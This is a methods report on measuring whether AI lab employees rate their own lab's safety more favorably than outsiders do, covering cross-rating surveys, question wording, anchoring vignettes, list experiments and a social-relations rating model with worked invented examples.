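# Measuring in-group favoritism at AI labs by comparing insiders' and outside ratings

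## What own-lab favoritism is and what else can look like it

In-group favoritism is the tendency to judge or treat one's own group more favorably than another group that behaved the same way. At an AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, it could affect how employees rate the company's safety and conduct. Suppose the staff of one lab, Lab A, rate its safety 8 out of 10 on average, while people outside the company rate it 6. The two-point gap may be due to favoritism, but it could also have other causes. The staff may know things the outsiders don't, they may be generous graders who would give any lab an 8, or the outsiders may simply be wrong.

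The size of the bias matters because people use insiders' judgments as evidence. An engineer with two job offers asks friends at both companies. Journalists and legislators do something similar on a larger scale. When Fortune (2026) covered an Anthropic researcher's resignation, it cited a July letter involving more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs as a sign of growing concern about AI. Others discount such testimony heavily. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, and quotes an investor who thought Anthropic's chief executive was sincere in proposing regulation but also thought the proposals would be good for his business. Neither reaction is based on a measurement of the bias. If staff overrate their own lab by half a point on a ten-point scale, their ratings are still useful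 after a small correction, but if they overrate it by three points, the ratings may be of little use.

### The definition and its two forms

An insider is a current employee of a lab. Own-lab favoritism is the part of an insider's rating of their own lab that comes from belonging to it, rather than from the lab's merits or the insider's better information. It is the difference between the rating they give now and the rating they would give if they worked somewhere else but had the same information and the same idea of what safety requires. Nobody can observe that second rating, so every method of measurement has to use a substitute for it.

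Ratings of labs matter mostly in comparison with one another, and insiders can distort the comparison by overrating their own lab or underrating rivals. Suppose Labs A and B both deserve a 6. One employee of Lab A gives A an 8 and B a 6, while a colleague gives A a 6 and B a 4. Both put their own lab two points ahead, but a regulator should discount the first employee's praise of A and the second employee's criticism of B. The regulator may not be able to tell from the scores alone which distortion is present, because someone who grades every lab two points too harshly, and then adds two for their own, would also answer 6 and 4. Telling them apart requires an independent estimate of what each lab deserves. Underrating rivals is easier to overlook because it can pass for high standards. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reports that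 Shaya Zarkesh, the former researcher, decided only after leaving that an earlier view of OpenAI's chief executive had been "far too cynical".

Social psychologists have shown that group membership alone can produce favoritism. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and colleagues split people into two groups on a trivial basis, such as which paintings they preferred, and asked them to divide money or points among other participants. People knew only the recipients' code numbers and groups, and could award nothing to themselves. They were fairly even-handed but still tended to give more to their own group, sometimes preferring a wider lead over the other group to a larger total for their own. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) stresses that this happened with no conflict of interest or earlier hostility between the groups. Staff of competing labs have both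 a commercial rivalry and colleagues they like, so some favoritism would be unsurprising. The experiments don't show how much to expect, because handing out points is a different task from rating a company's conduct. The paper also reviews evidence that members of low-status groups often disparaged their own group and viewed the dominant one favorably. A measure of own-lab favoritism therefore has to allow negative values, which might occur at a lab whose staff have come to accept its bad reputation.

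### Four other explanations of a high rating

Inside knowledge is accurate information about a lab that its staff have and outsiders lack. For example, an engineer who saw their lab delay a model because of a failed containment test, without ever announcing it, has a good reason to score the lab higher than its public record supports. Outside assessors often have little information beyond that record. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies, bases its grades largely on public policies, research, reporting and disclosures, plus a survey that five of nine companies completed (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

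What insiders know can also lower their rating. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described many employees who no longer believe their companies' unreleased models can be released safely. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior lab staff, said that safeguards have often been missing from models in internal use. Knowledge like this can completely hide favoritism. Suppose outsiders give a lab 6, and staff know of an undisclosed failure that should bring a fair score down to 4. If loyalty adds two points, the staff also answer 6, so the comparison shows no favoritism even though their rating is two points too high.

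Self-selection means that people join, or stay at, the lab they already thought best. Their opinion leads to their membership, whereas in favoritism membership leads to the opinion. Anthropic's founders are an example. The former OpenAI employees who started the company in 2021 were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards, so any low opinion they had of OpenAI would have formed before they had a rival company to favor. Departures can also raise a lab's average rating of itself. Suppose a lab hires five people who would score it 9 and five who would score it 5, for an average of 7. If three of the critics quit, the average rises to about 7.9, though nobody has changed their mind. Turnover is high enough for this to matter. Fortune (2025) reported retention rates for employees hired over the previous two years of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind,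 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. People also leave over pay, burnout and better offers, so these figures only limit how much sorting could have happened and don't show that safety drove it.

Two raters can agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about what counts as safe. An employee might give their lab an 8 because it tests its models more thoroughly than competitors do, while an outside expert gives it a 3 because no company can show that it would keep control of a system much smarter than people. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues similarly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problems of AI safety are hard but within reach of its approach, while things look grim to someone who thinks the problems are much harder than that. It is not always clear whether different standards are a rival explanation or a form of favoritism.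 People who join a lab can come to think that whatever their colleagues work on is the part of safety that matters. If they would drop that view on moving to a competitor, belonging to the lab produced it, and it is closer to favoritism than to honest disagreement, but a single survey usually can't show whether they would.

The fourth possibility is public loyalty, a favorable rating that does not match what the person privately believes. An employee with shares in a lab about to go public might give it a 9 in a survey that could reach the press and a 6 in private to a friend. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of whether labs follow their own safety rules, lists several reasons for employees to hold back. Research on group behavior suggests that people are more willing to be dishonest together when they share a reward, and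 a successful release or a rising company valuation could be such a reward. Employees may also fear breaching confidentiality agreements. The paper's proposed remedies include private interviews that staff have good reason to believe are anonymous.

Insiders sometimes seem to judge their labs more harshly in private than in public. TIME quoted a 2024 report in which many technical staff privately judged their labs' security too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker's sustained effort to steal their technology. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for employees in AI, counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. But people who go to a reporter or a report's authors are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so these examples show that private criticism exists but are weak evidence of how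 common it is.

### Two comparisons

A researcher can hold either the rater or the rated lab constant. Four invented averages show how the two comparisons differ.

| Who rates | Score for Lab A | Score for Lab B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff of Lab A | 8 | 5 |
| Staff of Lab B | 6 | 7 |

Reading across a row compares several labs as the same raters see them. Lab A's staff rate their own lab three points above Lab B. Leniency, a group's tendency to score every lab high or low, cannot explain this gap because it shifts both scores by the same amount. This assumes that the scale doesn't cap any scores, as it would if a generous rater wanted to give 12 but had to stop at 10. The gap could still reflect the labs' actual merits, since Lab A may really be three points safer, in which case its staff are right. They also know Lab A from the inside and Lab B mostly from the news, so even a fair-minded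 employee is comparing the two labs on unequal evidence.

Reading down a column compares several groups' views of the same lab, so Lab A's merits can't explain the difference between the 8 from its own staff and the 6 from Lab B's. Leniency again becomes a possible explanation, since one group may be more generous in general. Lab B's staff may also mark Lab A down because it is a rival. The two-point difference would then combine both groups' favoritism, and attributing all of it to Lab A's staff would overstate theirs. Replacing Lab B's staff with an independent panel means the outside raters don't work for a rival, but the panel has its own leniency and its own idea of what safety requires.

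The two main ways to measure own-lab favoritism both build on these comparisons. In a cross-rating survey, staff of several labs each rate all of those labs, including their own. The resulting table of ratings lets a researcher correct for both leniency and a lab's standing (how highly raters who do not work there rate it). The other method compares staff ratings with an outside rating, a score from an organization or panel that does not work for the labs. The difference is the gap, which in the opening example is 8 minus 6, or two points. The effects of inside knowledge and self-selection can remain with either method. Averaging over the table can correct for leniency, which affects a rater's scores for every lab, and for standing, which affects the scores a lab gets from every rater. It can't remove inside knowledge and self-selection because, like favoritism, they specifically affect how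 people rate their own employer. Telling them apart takes extra evidence, such as what happens to people's ratings when they change labs.

### The evidence on AI labs so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published survey in which staff of several AI labs rate all of those labs. The closest is from September and October 2019, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five organizations drawn at random from a longer list and rated how much they would trust each one to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). OpenAI averaged 1.50, Microsoft 1.43, DeepMind 1.37, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58.

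Zhang and colleagues also split the answers by type of workplace. Industry researchers did not rate the companies higher overall than academics did. They gave OpenAI 1.21, against 1.55 from academics, and Google 1.25, against 1.40. The two groups rated DeepMind almost identically, at 1.39 and 1.41, and industry researchers rated Microsoft slightly higher. Most of these differences could be noise. Only 19 people from industry rated OpenAI, and the standard error of the 0.34-point difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2.

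The main problem is that the published tables do not separate respondents by employer, which a larger sample would not have solved. The industry average for DeepMind combines scores from its own researchers with scores from researchers at other companies, such as Amazon. If DeepMind's researchers raise the average and the others lower it, the result can be close to the academics' average and hide both effects. Outside researchers can't separate the answers themselves, because the team withheld individual responses to protect respondents, who are easy to identify in a small field.

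More recently, AIWI began surveying the kind of insiders a favoritism study would need, but for a different purpose. Its anonymous questionnaire is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they are aware of, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle reports. AIWI tells respondents that it does not compare or rank companies, so making an employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt it. This is a sensible way to discourage respondents from protecting their employer's public image, but it also means the survey can't measure favoritism. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

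Other surveys ask lab staff about something else. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked experts at labs, universities and civil-society groups for their views on 50 statements about what labs should do. It received 51 responses, but did not score how well each lab does these things. Labs could collect ratings from their own employees, but few have committed to surveying them about anything related to safety. Of the company safety policies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed, only xAI's mentioned employee surveys, which would ask for predictions about future AI developments.

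Employees' behavior offers a few hints, not all of which suggest loyalty. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned with Anthropic's politics rather than their own boss's. But donors are a self-selected group, and someone can prefer a rival's politics while still thinking their own employer is the safer company.

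## Choosing the questions and recruiting staff from several labs

There is no published survey in which staff of several AI labs rate all the labs, so researchers have to write the questions and recruit the respondents themselves. Both steps can distort the results. If a question about safety is vague, employees can define safety in whatever way suits their lab. A sample of mostly contented employees will give their lab a high average even if none of them is biased.

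### Broad and specific questions

The simplest option is a broad question, such as "How responsible is this lab?" It is quick to answer and close to what journalists and regulators want to know. But employees may define "responsible" by what their own lab does, such as publishing a lot of safety research or releasing models slowly. Employees of different labs can then each sincerely rate their own lab highest, even if they agree on the facts.

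Psychologists have studied the same problem in people's ratings of themselves. In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people rated themselves more favorably relative to their peers on vague traits such as "sophisticated", which can describe many kinds of behavior, than on narrow ones such as "punctual". In another experiment, asking people to list their criteria did not change their self-ratings, but making them use a list that someone else had written lowered the ratings. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) also attribute inflated self-views to self-serving definitions of success, and mention a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work.

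Employees may feel less need to flatter their lab than to flatter themselves. A survey can check whether vague wording still affects their ratings by asking about both a broad trait and specific practices. Suppose Lab A's staff rate their own lab 2.5 points ahead of its rivals on "responsible", but only 0.8 points ahead on average across four specific practices. This would suggest that they judged "responsible" by criteria that flatter their lab. It wouldn't prove it, because the broad question also covers things that insiders know more about, such as how managers react to bad news.

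Specific questions leave less room for interpretation, but they usually leave some. Raters could answer yes to "Does it let outsiders test models before release?" whether a lab gives testers two days or two months, so it is better to state a minimum period. The choice of practices can also favor one lab over another. For example, a list with many items about published policies favors a lab that publishes a lot of them. One solution is to ask staff at every lab to suggest practices and use the same number from each. Another is to use the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Either way, employees would judge their lab partly by criteria that other people chose, which is the condition that lowered self-ratings in the 1989 experiment.

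### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

A rating from 0 to 10 shows how much better someone thinks one lab is than another, and lets them rate every lab high or every lab low. Its main weakness is that generous graders may give every lab an 8 or a 9, which leaves little room to express a preference.

Only one lab can come first in a ranking, so generous graders have to choose. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the labs are. Someone who would rate three labs 8, 7.9 and 2 gives the same ranking as someone who would rate them 8, 5 and 4. Raising one lab in a ranking also lowers another. If an employee moves their own lab from third place to first, the two labs that were ahead of it each drop a place, even if the employee thinks no worse of them than before. A ranking therefore can't distinguish overrating one's own lab from underrating its rivals, which a study of favoritism needs to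 do.

In a forced-choice question, respondents pick one of two options. These can be two labs, which is easier than ranking six at once, though six labs make fifteen pairs, so each person would see only a few. They can also be two compliments about the same lab, such as "tests its models thoroughly" and "responds quickly when staff raise concerns". Both are favorable, so a loyal employee can't simply pick the flattering one. This version can show what staff see as their lab's relative strengths, but not whether they think too highly of the lab overall, because even its harshest critics have to choose a compliment.

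Ratings are therefore the best main measure, with a few forced choices between pairs of labs as a check. Some people will give every lab a 7 to avoid seeming partisan, and asking them to choose between their own lab and a rival may show a preference that their ratings don't.

### Why "don't know" matters

Most employees know far more about their own lab than about its competitors. Someone required to rate a rival may guess from its reputation or choose the middle of the scale, and the researcher can't tell that answer from an informed one. Even among the experts surveyed in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 25.5% answered "I don't know" when asked whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks.

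Replacing "don't know" and missing answers with the overall mean can hide favoritism. Zhang and colleagues used this method when they calculated averages from their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Suppose Lab A's staff give their own lab an 8. Half of them give Lab B a 4, the other half don't know, and the overall mean is 6. Filling the gaps with 6 raises Lab B's average from 4 to 5 and cuts Lab A's lead from four points to three, although no one's rating has changed.

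Leaving these respondents out avoids that problem, but the people who do rate Lab B may be unrepresentative. They may have friends there or have rejected a job offer from it, and they may also see their own lab differently than their colleagues do. It is safer to compare the two labs' scores only among people who rated both and report how many could not rate each one. Researchers can add a short follow-up question about whether respondents know each lab from news coverage, from people who work there, or from having worked there themselves.

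### Five sample items

The following items combine the formats. For each one, respondents would answer about every lab in the survey, including their own, and could choose "don't know" or "prefer not to say".

1. How well does each lab manage the risk that its most capable models could cause serious harm? (0 = very badly, 10 = very well)
2. Before its latest major release, did each lab give an outside organization at least two weeks to test the model for dangerous abilities? (yes / no)
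3. Suppose that a week before a planned release, a lab's own testers found that the new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. How likely is each lab to postpone the release until it has fixed the problem? (0–100%)
4. Suppose an employee told senior managers that a colleague had carried out an important safety test badly. How likely is each lab to repeat the test? (0–100%)
5. Which of these two labs would be more likely to publish a full account of a serious safety failure that no outsider knew about? (several pairs of labs)

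The first item is broad because a single overall score is easiest to compare with an outside rating. The second has a correct answer whenever the lab or its testers have reported the arrangement publicly, so it also measures how much respondents know about each lab. If Lab A's staff often say no when the right answer for Lab B is yes, their low opinion of Lab B may come partly from ignorance. The third and fourth require predictions, which employees can give without disclosing anything that has already happened.

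"Don't know" and "prefer not to say" need to be separate options. An employee who knows that no outsider tested the latest model, but isn't free to reveal it, would choose "prefer not to say." If many employees choose it for their own lab but few choose it for rivals, the researcher learns that confidentiality is affecting the answers.

The survey should show the labs in random order, because people who always rate their own lab first may judge the others against it. It should also ask about employers last, since naming their company at the start might remind respondents of their loyalty to it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* put its question about workplace after its 50 statements.

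### Anchoring vignettes

Specific wording can't make everyone equally strict. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues published a method to correct for this in surveys that compare countries. In one of their examples, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. The researchers also asked everyone to rate several invented people, whose influence over government ranged from strong to very weak. Chinese respondents had a lower standard for saying that someone had influence. After the researchers adjusted for this, Mexico ranked above China.

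The invented cases are called anchoring vignettes. For AI labs, a vignette might read:

> Juniper is an AI company that tests every new model for dangerous abilities and publishes a summary of the results. One outside group gets two weeks to test each model before release. Last year Juniper released a model on schedule, although its own testers had asked for another month.

Every respondent reads this description and rates Juniper using the same question and scale as for the real labs. The researcher then compares each person's ratings of real labs with their rating of Juniper. Nobody works at Juniper or knows anything about it beyond those four sentences, so differences in its score should mostly reflect how strict each rater is.

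Suppose the staff of two labs give these average ratings. The scores for the real labs are the same as in the earlier example of two comparisons.

| Rated lab | Staff of Lab A | Staff of Lab B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Juniper (invented) | 7 | 5 |
| Lab A | 8 | 6 |
| Lab B | 5 | 7 |

Lab A's staff rate both their own lab and Juniper two points higher than Lab B's staff do. Both groups place Lab A one point above Juniper, so different standards, rather than favoritism, can explain their whole disagreement about Lab A. For Lab B, measuring against Juniper widens the gap between the groups from two points to four, because Lab B's staff place their lab two points above Juniper and Lab A's staff place it two points below. Lab B's staff may be overrating their lab, or Lab A's staff may be underrating a rival, and the vignette doesn't show which.

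Subtracting scores like this assumes that a strict grader takes off the same number of points everywhere on the scale. King and colleagues' simplest version avoids this assumption by recording only whether a person rates the real case above, level with or below the invented one. This loses detail, but using two or three invented labs of different quality recovers some of it. If someone rates a careless invented lab 3 and a careful one 8, the researcher can record whether they rate a real lab below the careless one, level with it, between the two, level with the careful one, or above it.

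The method depends on two further assumptions. Respondents must understand the vignette in the same way, which is why Juniper should not resemble a real company. If Lab B's staff recognize Lab A in the description, they may mark Juniper down out of rivalry. People must also apply the same standard to the invented case as to the real one. King and colleagues needed this to be true when people rated their own lives. In a favoritism study, an employee who forgives their own lab for something they criticize at Juniper violates this assumption, and the researcher wants to find such violations. Vignettes can therefore remove differences in general strictness while leaving favoritism in the scores.

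Vignettes about invented labs can also show whether staff of different labs care about different things. One vignette could describe a lab that tests its models very well but gives its board little power to stop a release, and another could describe a lab with a powerful board and mediocre tests. If Lab A's staff prefer the first and Lab B's staff prefer the second, part of their disagreement about the real labs probably comes from different views of what safety requires. Each vignette takes time to read, so a ten-minute survey has room for only two or three.

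### Whom to ask

Safety researchers, product engineers and policy staff see different parts of a company. A safety researcher may know that a test went badly, a product engineer may know how much pressure there was to release on time, and a policy employee may know what the company told regulators. If a survey reached mainly safety researchers at one lab and mainly product engineers at another, differences between jobs would look like differences between labs.

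To get a representative result, researchers usually sample each type of job separately and then weight the answers to match the lab's workforce. Suppose safety researchers are 10% of a lab's staff but 40% of those who reply, and they rate the lab 5 while everyone else rates it 8. The unweighted average is 6.8. Weighting the safety researchers at 10% raises it to 7.7. The researcher should also report each group's rating separately, because the people who run the tests may give a more informative rating than people who have never seen the results.

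Researchers should also ask staff what year they joined. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Early and recent recruits may therefore have different reasons for rating the company highly.

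A lab's employees are difficult to find because no public list of them exists. The lab could reach everyone by sending the invitations itself, but staff might then suspect that managers will see their answers. Researchers could instead collect names from published papers and professional networking sites, which works better for scientists than for other employees. Zhang and colleagues sampled authors at two conferences and acknowledged that their sample may underrepresent people in industry who work on products. Asking respondents to recruit their colleagues takes little effort, but friends tend to share opinions, so twenty replies obtained this way may provide little more information than five independent ones.

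### Who may refuse

Critics of a lab may avoid a survey because they fear being identified, or they may be especially keen to answer because they want someone to listen. Loyal employees may refuse to help with a project that could embarrass their company. It is therefore hard to predict whether the survey average will be too high or too low, but the possible size of the error is easy to calculate. If a quarter of a lab's staff reply and give it an average of 8, and the rest would have given it a 6, the true average is 6.5, so the survey average is 1.5 points too high.

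Errors that differ between labs distort the comparison most. Suppose two labs have equally biased staff, but one allows employees to take part and the other warns them not to. Critics at the second lab stay silent, so the average rating from its staff rises and they appear more biased than staff at the first.

Zhang and colleagues gathered public information about everyone they had contacted, including those who never replied. They found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. A favoritism study could make the same comparison using job type and seniority. It could also send one short question to a random sample of non-respondents, since someone who won't take a fifteen-minute survey might answer a thirty-second question.

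Confidentiality agreements may also keep employees from answering some questions. Employees can usually rate a lab 4 out of 10 without saying why, but answering a question about its last failed safety test might require them to disclose a secret. Asking for opinions and predictions lowers this risk but may not remove it, because agreements differ in what they cover. The best protection would be a written statement from each lab that staff may take part. If only some labs provide one, the researcher should report which did and compare their response rates with those of the others.

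Equity gives employees a financial reason to protect their lab's reputation. Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and later fell closer to $1 trillion. A swing that large could change the value of an employee's shares by more than several years' salary. One low rating in an anonymous survey is unlikely to affect the price, but staff may still worry that the combined results will. Asking whether respondents own shares won't help much if nearly everyone at a lab does. It is more useful to ask roughly how much of their wealth is in shares of each lab in the survey. Some people still own shares in a former employer, which gives them a stake in a rival's reputation too.

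### Protecting people in small groups

Researchers studying favoritism need to know where each respondent works, and ideally also their job, when they joined and what shares they own. Together these details can identify a person. For example, a lab may have thousands of employees but only three policy staff who joined before 2023, and a manager who saw their answers could probably guess who wrote which.

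*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* used separate questionnaires for people's names and their views, and published neither the demographic data nor the written comments. A survey of lab staff could protect anonymity further by having one organization confirm where people work and give each of them a random code that it doesn't record. A second organization would accept the codes and collect the answers, so neither could connect a name with a rating.

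Published averages can still reveal how a few employees answered. Suppose one table shows that 40 employees of a lab rated it 7.0 on average, and another shows that the 38 who don't work on policy rated it 7.2. The full group's scores add up to 280 and the smaller group's to 273.6, so readers can calculate that the two policy employees gave 6.4 points between them, or 3.2 each on average. To prevent this, the researcher should set a minimum group size, such as ten, and apply it both to the groups in each table and to any groups that readers could work out by subtraction. This will exclude some of the most interesting comparisons, such as those between small safety teams.

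### List experiments

Even with these protections, some people will give a more favorable answer than they believe. A list experiment allows them to admit something without revealing it in any individual answer. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, for example:

- I have lived in more than one country.
- I have worked at a university.
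- I usually travel to work by bicycle.
- I have given a talk at a conference this year.

Researchers randomly divide staff into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "My lab has released a model that I thought was not safe enough". Because the division is random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both groups. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.2, the extra 0.3 comes from the sensitive statement, so about 30% of staff agree with it.

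The protection fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because an answer of 5 reveals that each one is true of them. The list should therefore include at least one harmless statement that is true of very few people.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation that has nothing to do with the lab. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is

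√(V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of their answers. Take 400 respondents, half in each group. Suppose V₁ is 1 and the true share who agree with the sensitive statement is 30%. If agreeing with it is unrelated to the harmless statements, V₂ is 1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 1.21. The standard error is then √(2.21/200), about 10.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If the researcher had asked all 400 people directly and they had answered honestly, the standard error would have been 2.3 points and the margin 4.5. Matching that precision with a list experiment would take about 8,400 respondents, more than the whole staff of some labs.

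A list experiment is therefore best for one or two important statements, with the answers from all labs pooled. Comparing the result with the answers to a direct question shows how much people hold back. If 10% admit directly that their lab released a model they thought unsafe, and the list experiment gives an estimate of 40%, fear or loyalty is probably affecting the direct answers. A difference of ten points would be too small to distinguish from chance in a survey of this size. The technique can't correct an individual's 0-to-10 rating, and it has no effect on people who sincerely overrate their lab.

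### What surveys of insiders have managed

In August 2026 Anthropic showed that a lab can collect many answers from its own staff within days. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees' expectations about AI with those of the American public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the work, describes both surveys. Anthropic polled its staff from August 9 to 12 and received 1,334 replies, from every department. The polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions between August 11 and 23.

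The number of replies equals about a quarter of the 5,000 or more people Anthropic employed by November. Calculating a response rate would instead require the number of people the company invited in August. Anthropic also didn't weight the staff answers, so they may not represent the whole company.

Sacher and colleagues asked what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. They didn't ask anyone to rate a lab. Staff and the public differed most about the future, with 91% of staff expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. These differences don't measure own-lab favoritism, because employees could be more optimistic about AI in general without thinking any better of Anthropic than of its competitors.

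The design still has lessons for a survey of several labs. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Park notes that the analysis excluded the public's "don't know" answers, so it compared members of the public who felt able to answer with employees who may have been guessing. Answers can also change over time. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. If one lab's staff answered a month after another's, a similar change could be mistaken for a difference between the labs.

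An employer's poll is also a poor place to ask about the employer. Staff may be happy to give Anthropic their forecasts of when AI will make great discoveries, but less willing to tell it that a rival is safer. An outside organization would probably get franker answers but fewer responses.

Two older surveys run by outside organizers had very different response rates. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 55.4% of them replied. The organizers had chosen the experts individually, sent several reminders and held a workshop for them, which 21 attended. This approach gets busy people to answer, but the respondents are a small circle of specialists, many of whom may know the organizers, so the results reveal little about a typical employee.

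Respondents from labs agreed more strongly than the others with the practices the survey proposed, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The lab staff who took part were at least as demanding in their stated views as outside experts. They may have agreed more strongly because they believed their own labs already followed most of the practices, but the survey included no question about this.

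In 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed thousands of researchers instead of choosing experts one by one. They offered one in ten respondents a $250 gift card. Their survey took a median of 17 minutes, compared with 11 for the later one. Of the researchers contacted, 17% completed at least part of the 2019 survey. At a similar response rate, getting 100 replies from each of five labs would require contacting about 600 people at each, or 3,000 in total.

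Labs would be more likely to help if they were comfortable with rivals judging them, but the 2023 survey gives some reason to doubt that they are. One of its least popular statements was that labs should let researchers from other labs scrutinize powerful models before release. The average answer was mildly favorable, at 0.7, but 15.4% disagreed and 17.9% didn't know. A lab that opposed such inspections might still tolerate rivals' staff filling in a questionnaire about it, which is much less intrusive.

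## Cross-rating surveys: the design and the arithmetic

Once staff of several labs have rated all of those labs, including their own, the average ratings form a square table. Each row holds the ratings given by one lab's staff, and each column holds the ratings one lab received. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the ratings that staff gave their own employer. The researcher has to estimate what those diagonal ratings would have been if staff had treated their own lab like any other.

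### The rating model

A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = leniency of the rating group + standing of the rated lab + own-lab effect (own lab only) + error

In symbols, if Rᵢⱼ is the average rating that staff of lab i give lab j, then

Rᵢⱼ = Lᵢ + Sⱼ + eᵢⱼ for a rival

Rᵢᵢ = Lᵢ + Sᵢ + Oᵢ + eᵢᵢ for their own lab

L is a group's leniency, in points above or below the average group, so the leniencies add up to zero. S is a lab's standing, the score it would get from a group of average leniency that doesn't work there. O is the own-lab effect. The error, e, covers chance and any special opinion one group has of one lab. For example, staff who are one point harsher than average should give a rival with a standing of 6 about a 5.

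The own-lab effect isn't always favoritism, because inside knowledge and self-selection can also contribute to it.

The model is a variant of the social relations model, which psychologists use to study how people see one another. David Kenny developed the social relations model with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, and they published an account of it in 1984. It splits one person's opinion of another into three parts. In an example from *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010), Alan thinks Debby is very intelligent. He may think most people are very intelligent, most people may think Debby is, or he may have an especially high opinion of her. When the opinion is about liking, Back and Kenny call the first part, a rater's general tendency to like others, "leniency", and this report uses the same term. Kenny (1998) points out in *Social Relations Modeling Information* that organizations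 can take the place of people in the model.

In most studies of this kind, people rate only one another, so the diagonal is empty. *Self as the Target and the Perceiver* (Kwan, Diaz and colleagues, 2011) describes an extension that includes self-ratings. It treats a self-rating as the sum of how positively the person sees people in general, how positively others see that person, and a remainder specific to the self-rating. The own-lab effect is the same remainder, calculated for a company's staff instead of an individual.

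### A four-lab example

The invented averages below come from standings of 7, 6, 5 and 4 for Labs A to D, leniencies of −1, 0, 1 and 0 for their staff, own-lab effects of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and no error. Because these values are known, readers can check whether a method finds the right answer.

| Who rates | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff of Lab A | **8** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
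| Staff of Lab B | 7 | **7** | 5 | 4 |
| Staff of Lab C | 8 | 7 | **7** | 5 |
| Staff of Lab D | 7 | 6 | 5 | **4** |

The easiest calculation compares, within a row, the rating that staff give their own lab with the average they give its rivals. Lab A's staff give their own lab 8 and the others an average of 4, a lead of four points. This is twice the true effect, because Lab A has the highest standing, two points above the average of the other three. Lab D's staff rate their own lab exactly as an outsider of average leniency would, but they look excessively modest because they put it two points below its rivals.

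Comparing ratings within a column avoids this problem because every group is rating the same lab. Lab C's own staff give it a 7, and everyone else gives it an average of 4.67, a difference of 2.33 points. The true effect of favoritism is 1 point. The other 1.33 points arise because Lab C's staff rate every lab generously.

| Lab | Own lab minus rivals (row) | Own staff minus other staff (column) | True own-lab effect |
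|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| D | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Lab A's staff look the most biased when judged by rows, but Lab C's do when judged by columns. Both methods still give the right average, because gaps in standing between labs cancel exactly when the researcher averages over all the labs, and so do gaps in leniency. Simple differences are therefore good enough for estimating how much staff at these labs overrate their employers on average, but they can be badly wrong about any single lab.

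Kwan and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with an invented singer, Avani, who says after an audition that she was terrible but her friends were worse. The judges give her 10 out of 10. A psychologist who compared her opinion of herself with her opinion of her friends would think her conceited, while one who compared it with the judges' score would think her too modest. The first would overlook that she sings better than her friends, and the second that she is harsh about everyone.

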